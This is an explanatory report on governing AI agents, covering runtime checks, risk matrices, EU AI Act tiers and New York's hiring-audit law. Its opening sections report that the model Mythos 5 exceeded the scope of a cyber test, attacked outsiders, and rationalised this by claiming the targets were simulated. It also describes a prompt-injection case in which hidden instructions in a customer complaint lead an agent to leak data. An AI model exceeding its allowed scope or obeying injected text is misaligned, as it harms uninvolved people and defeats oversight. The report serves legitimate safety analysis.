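An agent in these benchmarks can usually finish its job without breaking a rule. The pressure to break one is greater when that looks like the only way to finish. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave several models a difficult cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The usual cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

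*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the worst case in simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary. The researchers added facts to that summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let Mythos 5 carry on with the task and, separately, asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

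After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After sixteen, it still went ahead with the attack in every replay, so its ability to give the right answer had no visible effect on what it did.

The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 replays. The plain prohibition worked far better than the model's own recognition that the act was harmful. But a 12% failure rate is still very high for an act this serious, and with so few replays the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition also appeared in a summary that contained contradictory statements. Operators would normally put such a rule in the agent's main instructions, where the agent might be more likely to follow it.

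Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". It often claimed that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave reasons that didn't support the claim. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. This is a problem for any rule that relies on the agent to establish the facts. "Refund damaged goods only" may do little to restrain the refund agent if it tends to find goods damaged whenever that would close the case.

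They also suggest that the model's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This is a hypothesis, because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. If it's right, a company that checks its agent by asking it questions about the policy will learn little about what the agent does a hundred steps into a hard task.

Six of the seven other models that the researchers tested in the replays also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Several newer Anthropic models rarely or never did, but they more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, so they may not show the same restraint in ordinary work.

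When Mythos 5 held back in these scenarios, it mainly cited practical obstacles, and less often said that the attack was out of scope or harmful. A log with no violations can therefore come from an agent that follows the rule, or from one that hasn't yet had a good opportunity to break it.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A check outside the model doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. But many such checks look at one action at a time, so they would miss the account takeover described earlier, in which the permissions allowed every step. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Maurits Kaptein, Vassilis-Javed Khan and Andriy Podstavnychy gave a formal argument for checking the whole sequence instead. They write a policy as:

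π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- *A* is the agent, along with registered facts about it, such as its purpose and owner.
- *P* is the path so far, meaning every step the agent has completed, with its inputs and outputs.
- *s* is the action that the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

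One example policy covers leaks. Every document has a sensitivity level. If the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the score is the highest level among the documents it has read so far, divided by the highest level possible. Any other action scores zero. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4 and an agent is preparing a report for a supplier.

| Proposed action | Highest level read so far | Score |
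|---|---|---|
| Read the public price list (level 0) | None | 0 |
| Email the supplier | 0 | 0 |
| Read a confidential merger plan (level 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Email the supplier again | 3 | 0.75 |

If the company blocks everything that scores above 0.5, the first email goes out and the second doesn't. A system that approves types of action in advance can't treat the two emails differently, because it checks only who the agent is and what type of action it proposes, and these are the same for both. It must either permit both, in which case the merger plan may leak, or forbid both, in which case the agent can't do its job. No list of approved actions can therefore enforce this rule.

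The argument is sound, though nearly true by definition. A permission system that withdrew the email tool as soon as the agent opened a confidential file would work, but it would be using the path. A company could also let one agent read files and another send emails, but this works only if the two don't exchange messages. That possibility is one reason the function includes Σ.

The leak policy is also crudely cautious, scoring the second email at 0.75 even if it only thanks the supplier for lunch. A human approver could release the email, but the company would then again be asking people to read a stream of alerts.

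*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each looks normal, but together they suggest that someone is splitting a large sum to avoid attention. A check that keeps no record of earlier requests would approve all five, just as it would approve the refund fraudster's five claims of $190. A running total of each customer's refunds would catch the fraudster.

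Some useful rules don't depend on the path. Kaptein and his co-authors propose storing a digital fingerprint of the agent's approved definition, including its prompt and tools, and refusing to start the agent if its current fingerprint differs. This check would have caught the store-credit tool that the retailer's engineer added in July, even if the engineer didn't realise the change needed a review. It would have missed the supplier's June update unless the fingerprint also covered the underlying model.

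The paper contains no experiments, and two of its authors work at Kyvvu, whose software is its reference implementation. The checking software combines the scores of all policies into the probability that an action breaks at least one of them, calculated as if the policies were independent. If ten policies each give a harmless action a score of 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which might be enough to block the action. Kyvvu's software treats the scores as severity ratings rather than true probabilities, because nobody yet has enough records of real violations to calibrate them.

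### Rules that need judgement

Even a check that keeps a record of every step needs a condition that software can evaluate, such as "No more than $200 per customer per month". Software can't evaluate "Original packaging, with some exceptions", because somebody has to decide what deserves an exception. CXBench used a language model to judge requirements of this kind, including the ban on misleading promises. Of the 466 runs that reached the right result by a faulty procedure, 329 passed the fixed software checks and failed only on the model's judgement.

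The retailer could make the vague rule precise, but then the agent would turn away a customer whose box fell apart in the post. The retailer could instead ask a second language model to decide, which is flexible but brings back the uncertainty the software check was supposed to remove. If the second model is wrong in 5% of cases, the rule has an error rate of about 5%, even if the program that carries out the model's decisions never fails.

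A software control on one step also does little to make an agent follow the rules on other steps. In CXBench's standard set-up, the agent can only prepare a draft, and software submits it after the customer has confirmed the details. GPT-5.4 got both the result and the procedure right in 20.8% of tasks under this set-up, and in 0.8% when it could submit by itself. Almost all of that difference came from checks on the submission step itself. When Yu and colleagues left those checks out, the figures were 20.8% and 18.3%, a difference well within chance. The software control ensured that the customer confirmed the details, but had no measurable effect on whether the agent met its other obligations.

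Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions, because software that can only block actions can't make an agent act. Suppose the retailer must tell every customer within a day when her refund will arrive. Joshi and colleagues point out that common policy engines return only "permit" or "deny" and have no built-in way to express or waive a duty that follows from a permitted action. These engines also tend to settle conflicts between rules by their order in a list or by a priority number, neither of which shows whose authority should prevail. Joshi and colleagues' prototype attaches the duty to the permission, sets a deadline, and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. This is an improvement, but it still relies on the agent to send the message.

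Kaptein and his co-authors also assumed that agents don't study the checks and plan around them. In March 2026 they considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of the time, but fragile. It looks more fragile after that summer, when Mythos 5 argued its way past the limits of its task and OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The assumption matters most for agents that can write and run their own programs, since one approved step may contain many actions that were never checked. For high-risk uses, they recommend restricting that ability or confining it to a closed environment.

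## How risk scores and tiers can misrank risks

Kaptein and his co-authors would restrict agents most tightly in high-risk uses, so somebody has to decide which uses are high-risk. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a table with probability or frequency along one side and severity along the other. The designer of the matrix assigns each cell a tier, such as low, medium or high. An assessor then estimates both values for a hazard and reads the tier from the matching cell.

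Larger risks should get higher tiers. The usual measure of a risk's size is its expected loss, or probability multiplied by severity, so a 10% chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $5,000. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example in which an American military standard misranks two fuel leaks. The first releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the second releases ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, but the first gets a medium rating because a one-ounce spill is negligible, while the second gets a high rating. Yet the first leak happens 840 times a week and loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second.

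The ranking is wrong because the assessor rates the severity of a single spill, and the top frequency category has no upper limit. Assessors of AI agents can easily make the same mistake, because agents often repeat small actions. If the refund agent overpays postage by $1 on 5,000 refunds a week, the retailer loses $5,000 a week, but a $2,000 fraud once a week will probably score higher.

### Cox's analysis

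Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also rate smaller risks above larger ones, and for some sets of hazards they lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

A four-cell matrix is enough to show how this happens. Suppose probability and severity both range from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each at 0.5.

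| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.5 | Medium | High |
| Probability below 0.5 | Low | Medium |

A hazard with probability 0.45 and severity 0.45 has an expected loss of 0.2025 and falls in the low cell. One with probability 0.1 and severity 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.06 but falls in a medium cell. A company that prioritizes medium risks over low ones would spend money on the second hazard before the first, although the first has more than three times the expected loss.

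Giving severe harms extra weight is reasonable, especially if nobody can reverse them, but that can't justify this matrix, because it gives frequent trivial harms just as much extra weight as rare severe ones. For example, a hazard with probability 0.6 and severity 0.1 also lands in a medium cell.

A hazard in the high tier always has a larger expected loss than one in the low tier, because every expected loss in the low cell is below 0.25 and every one in the high cell is above it. Expected losses in the medium tier run from almost 0 to almost 0.5, so they overlap with both. If hazards fall evenly across the table, only 12.5% of random pairs consist of one high and one low hazard. In every other pair, the two hazards either share a tier or may be ranked in the wrong order.

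More cells make the tiers finer but don't remove the overlap. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains Cox's theorem, which starts by requiring only that every risk in the top tier be larger than every risk in the bottom tier. A high cell and a low cell then can't share an edge. Expected loss rises along the edge, so a hazard just on the low side at the upper end would be larger than a hazard just on the high side at the lower end. Designers therefore have to put a middle tier between them, and by the same reasoning its risks will overlap with those of its neighbours.

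How often a risk matrix misranks hazards depends on how probability and severity are related. If they are independent and hazards are spread evenly across the four-cell table, a hazard rated medium poses a greater risk than one rated low about 83% of the time. If more severe hazards are also more likely, most hazards fall in the low and high cells, and the matrix ranks them well. It ranks hazards poorly when the more severe ones are less likely.

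*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's construction, in which probability and severity always add up to the same total. If the total is 0.75, a hazard with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 has a probability in the same range. It lands in the low cell, and its expected loss (probability times severity) is at least 0.125. A hazard with a severity above 0.5 has a probability below 0.25, so it lands in a medium cell, but its expected loss is below 0.125. The same happens when the probability is above 0.5 and the severity is below 0.25. Every medium hazard therefore has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the matrix gets all of these comparisons wrong, while tossing a coin would get half of them right on average.

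Real hazards don't fall exactly on such a line, but the more severe ones are often rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents, which makes those accidents rarer. AI fits this pattern too, since it gives wrong answers every day but hardly ever causes disasters.

Researchers tested this concern on 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, close to the worst case. Even so, the matrix ranked the real infections correctly across tiers, and the researchers found reversals only after adding invented hazards that fitted the same trend. The matrix was still coarse, with risks in the lowest tier differing by a factor of 1,000. Cox's result is therefore a good reason to check a matrix against any available numbers, but it doesn't show that most matrices in use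 are worse than chance.

### Arbitrary scores and boundaries

Many organisations number the levels of likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Krisper objects that these numbers only give an order, like places in a race, so their product has no clear meaning. Suppose hazard A scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and hazard B scores 3 for both. Their products are 5 and 9, so B ranks as worse. If the organisation instead numbers the same levels with 1 as the worst, the products stay the same, but a lower product now means a worse risk, so A ranks first. If each level stands for five times the likelihood or impact of the one below it, the two risks are equal.

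JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that recommended risk matrices. Five of the papers gave the worst risks the lowest scores, while others gave them the highest. The reviewers also found that small changes to the category boundaries could greatly change the ranking. In one typical scale, the top category began at $20 million, so a loss of $20 million and a loss of $50 billion got the same score. A tier for "severe" AI harm that starts at thousands of deaths has the same weakness, because it also includes the end of humanity.

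An assessor can also lower a tier by dividing one danger into several. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster sees a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. The service warns only if a category reaches 10%, so it issues no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. On another day, with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, it does issue one. Taggart and Wilke propose nesting the categories, so that the forecaster estimates the chance of moderate rain or worse, then severe rain or worse, then extreme rain. A company rating the risk that an agent leaks customer data should do the same with small, large and very large leaks.

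People are most tempted to interpret vague boundaries in their own favor when a lot of money depends on the result. Krisper notes that in the car safety standard ISO 26262, one exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those that an average driver meets monthly or more often. Something that happens eight times a year could go in either level. Choosing the lower one can reduce the required safety level from D to C, which halves the development effort, so even an honest engineer may find the lower level more natural.

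### When to choose the higher tier

So far each hazard had a known probability and severity, but an assessor often doesn't know which tier a system belongs in. Let *p* be the probability that the system is high-risk, *a* the loss from unnecessarily putting it in the high tier, such as delay and wasted safeguards, and *b* the loss from wrongly putting it in the low tier.

If the assessor chooses the high tier, she makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*)*a*. If she chooses the low tier, the expected cost is *pb*. The high tier is therefore better when

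(1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, or *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If wrongly choosing the low tier is 20 times as bad as wrongly choosing the high tier, the assessor should choose the high tier whenever the probability that the system belongs there is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. She should therefore choose it even if she is 95% sure that the system doesn't belong there.

The formula is standard in other fields. Taggart and Wilke use it to design flood warnings for an imaginary town. If the townspeople think missing a flood is three times as bad as a false alarm, the town should warn when the probability of a flood reaches 25%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives it for software that sorts cases into classes, and warns against measuring the costs from different starting points. For risk tiers, *b* is only the extra harm from using the lower tier's safeguards on a dangerous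 system. If the stronger safeguards would prevent only half of the harm the system would otherwise do, *b* falls from 20 to 10, and the cut-off rises to 9.1%.

This explains why a company might apply its strictest safeguards to a model whenever it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with Astra. When a miss would be catastrophic, waiting for proof is a bad policy. But acting without proof produces many false alarms. Of 21 systems exactly at the 4.8% cut-off, about 20 will carry safeguards they don't need. This can still be the right choice, because the one correct classification prevents as much loss as the 20 false alarms cause.

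The formula also works in reverse. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* explains that, in medicine, a threshold of *p* implies that one missed case is as bad as (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms. A company that moves a model up a tier at a probability of 1% is acting as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" means a threshold of zero, since no test can rule out a hidden ability completely. In practice somebody decides how much doubt is enough, and outsiders can't tell whether that person chose 0.1% or 10%, so they can't work out the ratio.

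If weak tests leave some doubt about every model, a very low threshold puts every model in the top tier, and the tier no longer helps anyone decide where to look first. False alarms then do more harm, because a reviewer who is busy with a harmless system can't examine a dangerous one. If *a* rises from 1 to 5 while *b* stays at 20, the cut-off rises from 4.8% to 20%. Better tests avoid much of this problem, because they move most systems well away from the threshold.

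### Low-risk parts and a high-risk whole

A company can also rate each tool correctly and still misjudge an agent that uses several of them. Suppose an assessor rates three of the refund agent's abilities separately. The agent can read customers' orders and send emails, as clerks do. It can also read messages from strangers, which seems harmless because reading changes nothing. Each ability might reasonably get a low rating.

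Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains why an agent is dangerous when it can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out. Language models can't reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from instructions in the text they read. An attacker could therefore hide a request in a complaint about a broken kettle, telling a retailer's agent to look up other customers' addresses and email them to him. If the agent complies, it leaks customer data while using each ability for its ordinary purpose.

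If the agent can't read private data, the attacker has nothing to steal. If it doesn't read untrusted content, he can't give it instructions, and if it can't send messages out, the data can't reach him. So an agent with any two of these abilities carries almost no risk of this leak, while an agent with all three carries a serious risk.

No formula for combining the three ratings can solve this problem. Compare the refund agent with one that reads private orders, reads the company's own price list, and sends emails. All three abilities again get low ratings, so any formula that uses only the ratings must give both agents the same result. But only the refund agent lets a stranger supply the instructions, and to see that difference the assessor has to know what the abilities do together.

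Willison lists such attacks on products from Microsoft, GitHub, GitLab and many others. The companies fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data could get out. But a company can't fix combinations that its customers assemble. GitHub's tool for AI agents had all three ingredients on its own, because it could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

According to AgentWiki, researchers at Meta proposed an "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three must not operate autonomously. The refund agent needs all three, so an employee would have to supervise it. Alternatively, the retailer could weaken one property, for instance by limiting the agent to sending fixed messages to the address on the order. The rule is easy to apply and rightly targets the combination of properties,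 but it covers only this one type of attack. An agent with no access to private data could still follow a stranger's instructions and pay him $190.

Low risks can also add up without interacting. If a company runs 20 separate systems, each with a 4% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 56%. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users can't aggregate the risks in a matrix or say how many low risks equal a medium one.

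### What tiers are good for

People still use matrices despite these criticisms, partly because they are quick. Julian Talbot (2018), writing for people who run risk workshops, argues that matrices prompt a useful discussion, provide some consistency, and direct decision-makers' attention to the biggest risks. He thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. Analysing 300 AI tools for 40 hours each would take a company 12,000 hours. Sorting them in 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, and the company could then spend 800 hours analysing the 20 that look most worrying. The sorting will contain mistakes, but the company probably wouldn't analyse all 300 in full anyway.

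Risk tiers make the treatment of systems consistent once somebody has rated them, but the ratings themselves can differ from one rater to another. Cox warned that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings, and the standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues also reports significant variation between raters.

There is little evidence that risk matrices lead to better decisions. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that they do. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues later ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, described in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021). In the first, participants compared flood risks using either a matrix or a short paragraph of text. Those with a standard matrix got 7.60 of 18 comparisons right on average and those with text got 7.21, a difference that could easily be due to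 chance. In the second, matrices did slightly better than text on a broader score that included simpler questions.

Changing the labels helped much more. Each level on the scales was five times the one below it, but the usual labels run from 1 to 5. When Sutherland and colleagues labelled the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead, the average score rose from 7.61 to 10.39. Any organisation whose scales work this way could easily make this improvement. However, the experiments tested whether people understood one or two risks, not whether organisations prevented more harm, and most participants had no experience with matrices.

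Colour-coding may distort people's choices about which risks to reduce. In *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet summarising research, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. If scores above 50 are red, a manager with this bias would rather cut one project's score from 51 to 49 than another's from 74 to 52. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving out colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

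### When numbers or scenarios work better

A company can usually manage frequent, countable events better with a continuous estimate than with a tier. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount. If it refuses an honest payment, it loses a 2% profit and also annoys the customer, which costs it about $20. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth about $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

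The retailer's $200 limit is much cruder, because it depends only on the amount. A suspicious claim for $190 goes through automatically, while an employee has to review a $210 refund to a customer of ten years. With a year of records, the retailer could estimate the probability of fraud for each claim and have an employee review those with the largest expected loss. It would still need a cut-off to decide which claims to review, but it would apply it after estimating the losses instead of discarding most of the information at the start.

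For less frequent losses, Krisper recommends estimating a range for each quantity and simulating thousands of possible outcomes. Krisper's research group is developing software for this. The simulations produce a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount. Executives might learn that a project has a 3% chance of causing losses of over $1 million in a year, and decide whether they can accept that. A matrix requires similar guesses but doesn't show how uncertain they are.

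Simulation works poorly when the guesses fed into it are based on almost no evidence. If experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere between 0.01% and 10%, the results will mostly reflect their disagreement while looking more rigorous. The probability of an attack is also unstable, since attackers change their methods when a defence works.

In such cases, tracing how the harm would happen is often more useful. An article published by Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping accident scenarios and checking the controls that should stop them. For the refund agent, the team would follow a malicious message from the inbox to the order database to the outgoing email, and ask what would stop it at each step. If nothing would, they could restrict which addresses the agent can email.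 They could do this without agreeing on how likely the attack is, but they would have to think of the attack first, and a product manager who has never heard of hidden instructions in a customer's message probably won't.

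## How AI systems are sorted into tiers in practice

A regulator can't trace accident scenarios for every AI system on the market, and a company with 300 AI tools can't do it for every tool. Both usually sort systems by a feature that is easier to establish than how dangerous the system is. Four features are common: what the system is for, how much computing power its developer used to train the model, what the model can do in tests, and how freely an agent may act.

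The EU AI Act wouldn't class the retailer's refund agent as high-risk, because paying refunds isn't on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The agent's underlying model may have been trained with enough computing power to fall under the Act's rules for the most powerful models, but those rules bind the supplier, and giving the agent a payment tool doesn't change how much computing power the training took. The supplier's capability tests cover dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Only a rule based on permissions would classify the agent differently if the retailer raised the refund limit from $200 to $20,000.

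| Sorting rule | What someone must establish | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose the provider has stated | The provider describes the purpose favourably, or customers use the system for something else |
| Training compute | The number of calculations used in training | A capable model that was cheap to train stays below the line |
| Tested capability | Whether the model can do a dangerous task | Results are ambiguous or arrive too late |
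| Autonomy and permissions | What the agent can do without a human | Permissions grow after the rating |

### Intended use in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans a few practices and places its heaviest remaining duties on high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document the system and arrange human oversight, among other things. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo an outside assessment under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. AI in a medical device can qualify this way. Or it may be intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

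*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that an agent's tier depends on its use, not its architecture. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk, while an agent that runs a company's marketing budget is not. If the retailer started using its refund agent to screen job applicants, the retailer would be changing the agent's intended purpose and would take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system.

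The provider supplies much of the evidence for its own tier. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. A provider can also decide that a system within Annex III is exempt under Article 6(3) because it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, the system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

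A tool that files job applications by date would probably be exempt, unlike one that ranks the applicants. A tool that summarises each application for a recruiter is harder to classify. The provider could call this preparatory work, but if the recruiter reads only the summaries, their decision depends on what the tool includes.

A provider can rely on the exemption without an authority's approval. According to HumanXAI (2026), a site about AI rules, the provider must document its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The exemption can save the provider money. Research for the European Commission in 2021 estimated that compliance for one high-risk product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.

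The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the dates after that summer's amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus:

- Duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026.
- Duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I start on 2 August 2028.
- An Annex III system already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt until someone substantially modifies it, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

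A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore sell it without meeting the requirements until it substantially changes the tool, while a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must comply from the start. The postponement gives companies time to prepare, but the exemption for existing systems gives them a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

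The amendments also narrowed the first route. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives practical examples of what is and isn't high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*.

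### Whether assessors reach the same tier

Sorting by purpose works only if different people put the same system in the same tier. In an early test, the German organisation appliedAI used drafts of the Act to classify 106 systems that companies used in their own operations. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reported that 18% were high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases mostly involved critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the law has since changed and the study didn't consider the Article 6(3) exemption.

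A larger study in 2026, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, collected 2,451 AI uses from the websites of 628 German start-ups. Five language models classified each use by vote, and two human reviewers checked the results. Of the 559 start-ups that could be classified, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had only duties to be transparent with users, and 48.3% were low-risk. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk was too low, at least for German start-ups.

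That conclusion doesn't follow, because the Commission estimated the share of applications that were high-risk, whereas the institute labelled each start-up by its riskiest application. The start-ups had about four applications each. If 7% of all applications were high-risk and they were spread at random, about 25% of start-ups (1 − 0.93⁴) would have at least one. A start-up's applications are probably similar, so the share of applications that are high-risk is likely to be above 7%, but the published figures don't show that it is above 15%. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which would lower the figure further.

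The language models' labels matched the final ones for 89.6% of the classified start-ups. When the models were wrong, they mostly rated the risk too high. They put 197 start-ups in the high-risk tier, and the reviewers moved 55 of them down, so relying on the models alone would have raised the high-risk share from 25% to 35%. The reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own, which may have influenced them, so people and models working separately would probably agree less than 89.6% of the time.

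Many of the hard cases depended on facts that a product description rarely includes. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which is part of the energy supply. A program that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk but can easily become high-risk if it also uses the characteristics of individual employees.

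*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports how five AI ethics experts classified two open source systems. The first ranks job applicants' CVs, and all five experts put it in the high-risk tier. The second outlines organs in medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three experts considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited, and one couldn't tell.

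The researchers had picked the second system because its classification was open to dispute, and two systems are far too few to estimate how often experts disagree. But the disagreement was serious, because a provider may sell a high-risk system once it meets the requirements but may not sell a prohibited one at all. Missing information may explain some of the disagreement, since the researchers' software looks for 44 facts about a system and the scan tool's documentation left 39 of them unknown.

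People who build AI systems also struggle with the questions. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of one large company a web tool that led them through the Act's tests. Most used it to classify a system of their own. In the second and larger round, 21 of 67 participants said particular questions were difficult. Nine of them named the question about outside assessments under other EU laws, which requires some knowledge of 20 pieces of legislation. In the first round, several participants judged whether their system was prohibited by imagining how someone might misuse it, although the test concerns its intended use. The study measured difficulty and confidence, so it doesn't show how many employees chose the wrong tier.

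A small firm without lawyers may use a free online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. One chatbot answered a question wrongly with one underlying model and answered the same question correctly with a newer one. In another conversation, a chatbot wrongly called a system prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The user was right, but a provider hoping for a lower tier would also object to a correct classification.

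Most of the checkers also cover little beyond a system's tier. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk systems, but only four or five covered any given requirement for high-risk systems, such as data governance, record-keeping or cybersecurity. A company could therefore classify its system correctly and still know very little about what it must do to comply.

### When an organisation decides whether a rule covers it

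Unlike most of these assessors, an organisation that decides whether a costly rule applies to its own systems has a stake in the answer. The best-studied example is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish it, and notify applicants.

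New York City's law on AI in hiring covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's final rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software, depending on how each describes its hiring process. According to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), an earlier proposal would have required audits from employers using most such tools.

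For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't establish that any of the other employers had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use an AI hiring tool, might consider its tool outside the law's scope, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

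The size of the problem depends almost entirely on how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, and nobody knows that number. If 20 did, 18 reports would mean 90% compliance with the duty to publish. If 200 did, compliance would be 9%.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.76, below the 0.8 that US regulators commonly treat as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. This may be because the tools do select groups at similar rates, or because employers with worse results kept them private. The local law doesn't forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could attract a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the law's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

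Later counts were higher but still small. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public audit reports by early November 2024 and audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 potential violations that it had missed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit, which called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate reviews. The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI.

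So the law had weaknesses in both its enforcement and its rules. Better inspectors could have caught more of the 17 potential violations, and Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But an inspector can't penalise an employer that has legitimately described its tool as one factor among many, and fixing that would require changing the rules.

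Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers responded to the law by avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city hadn't taken any enforcement action. This would reduce discrimination only if the people who took over the screening were fairer than the software, and the law doesn't require audits of human screening.

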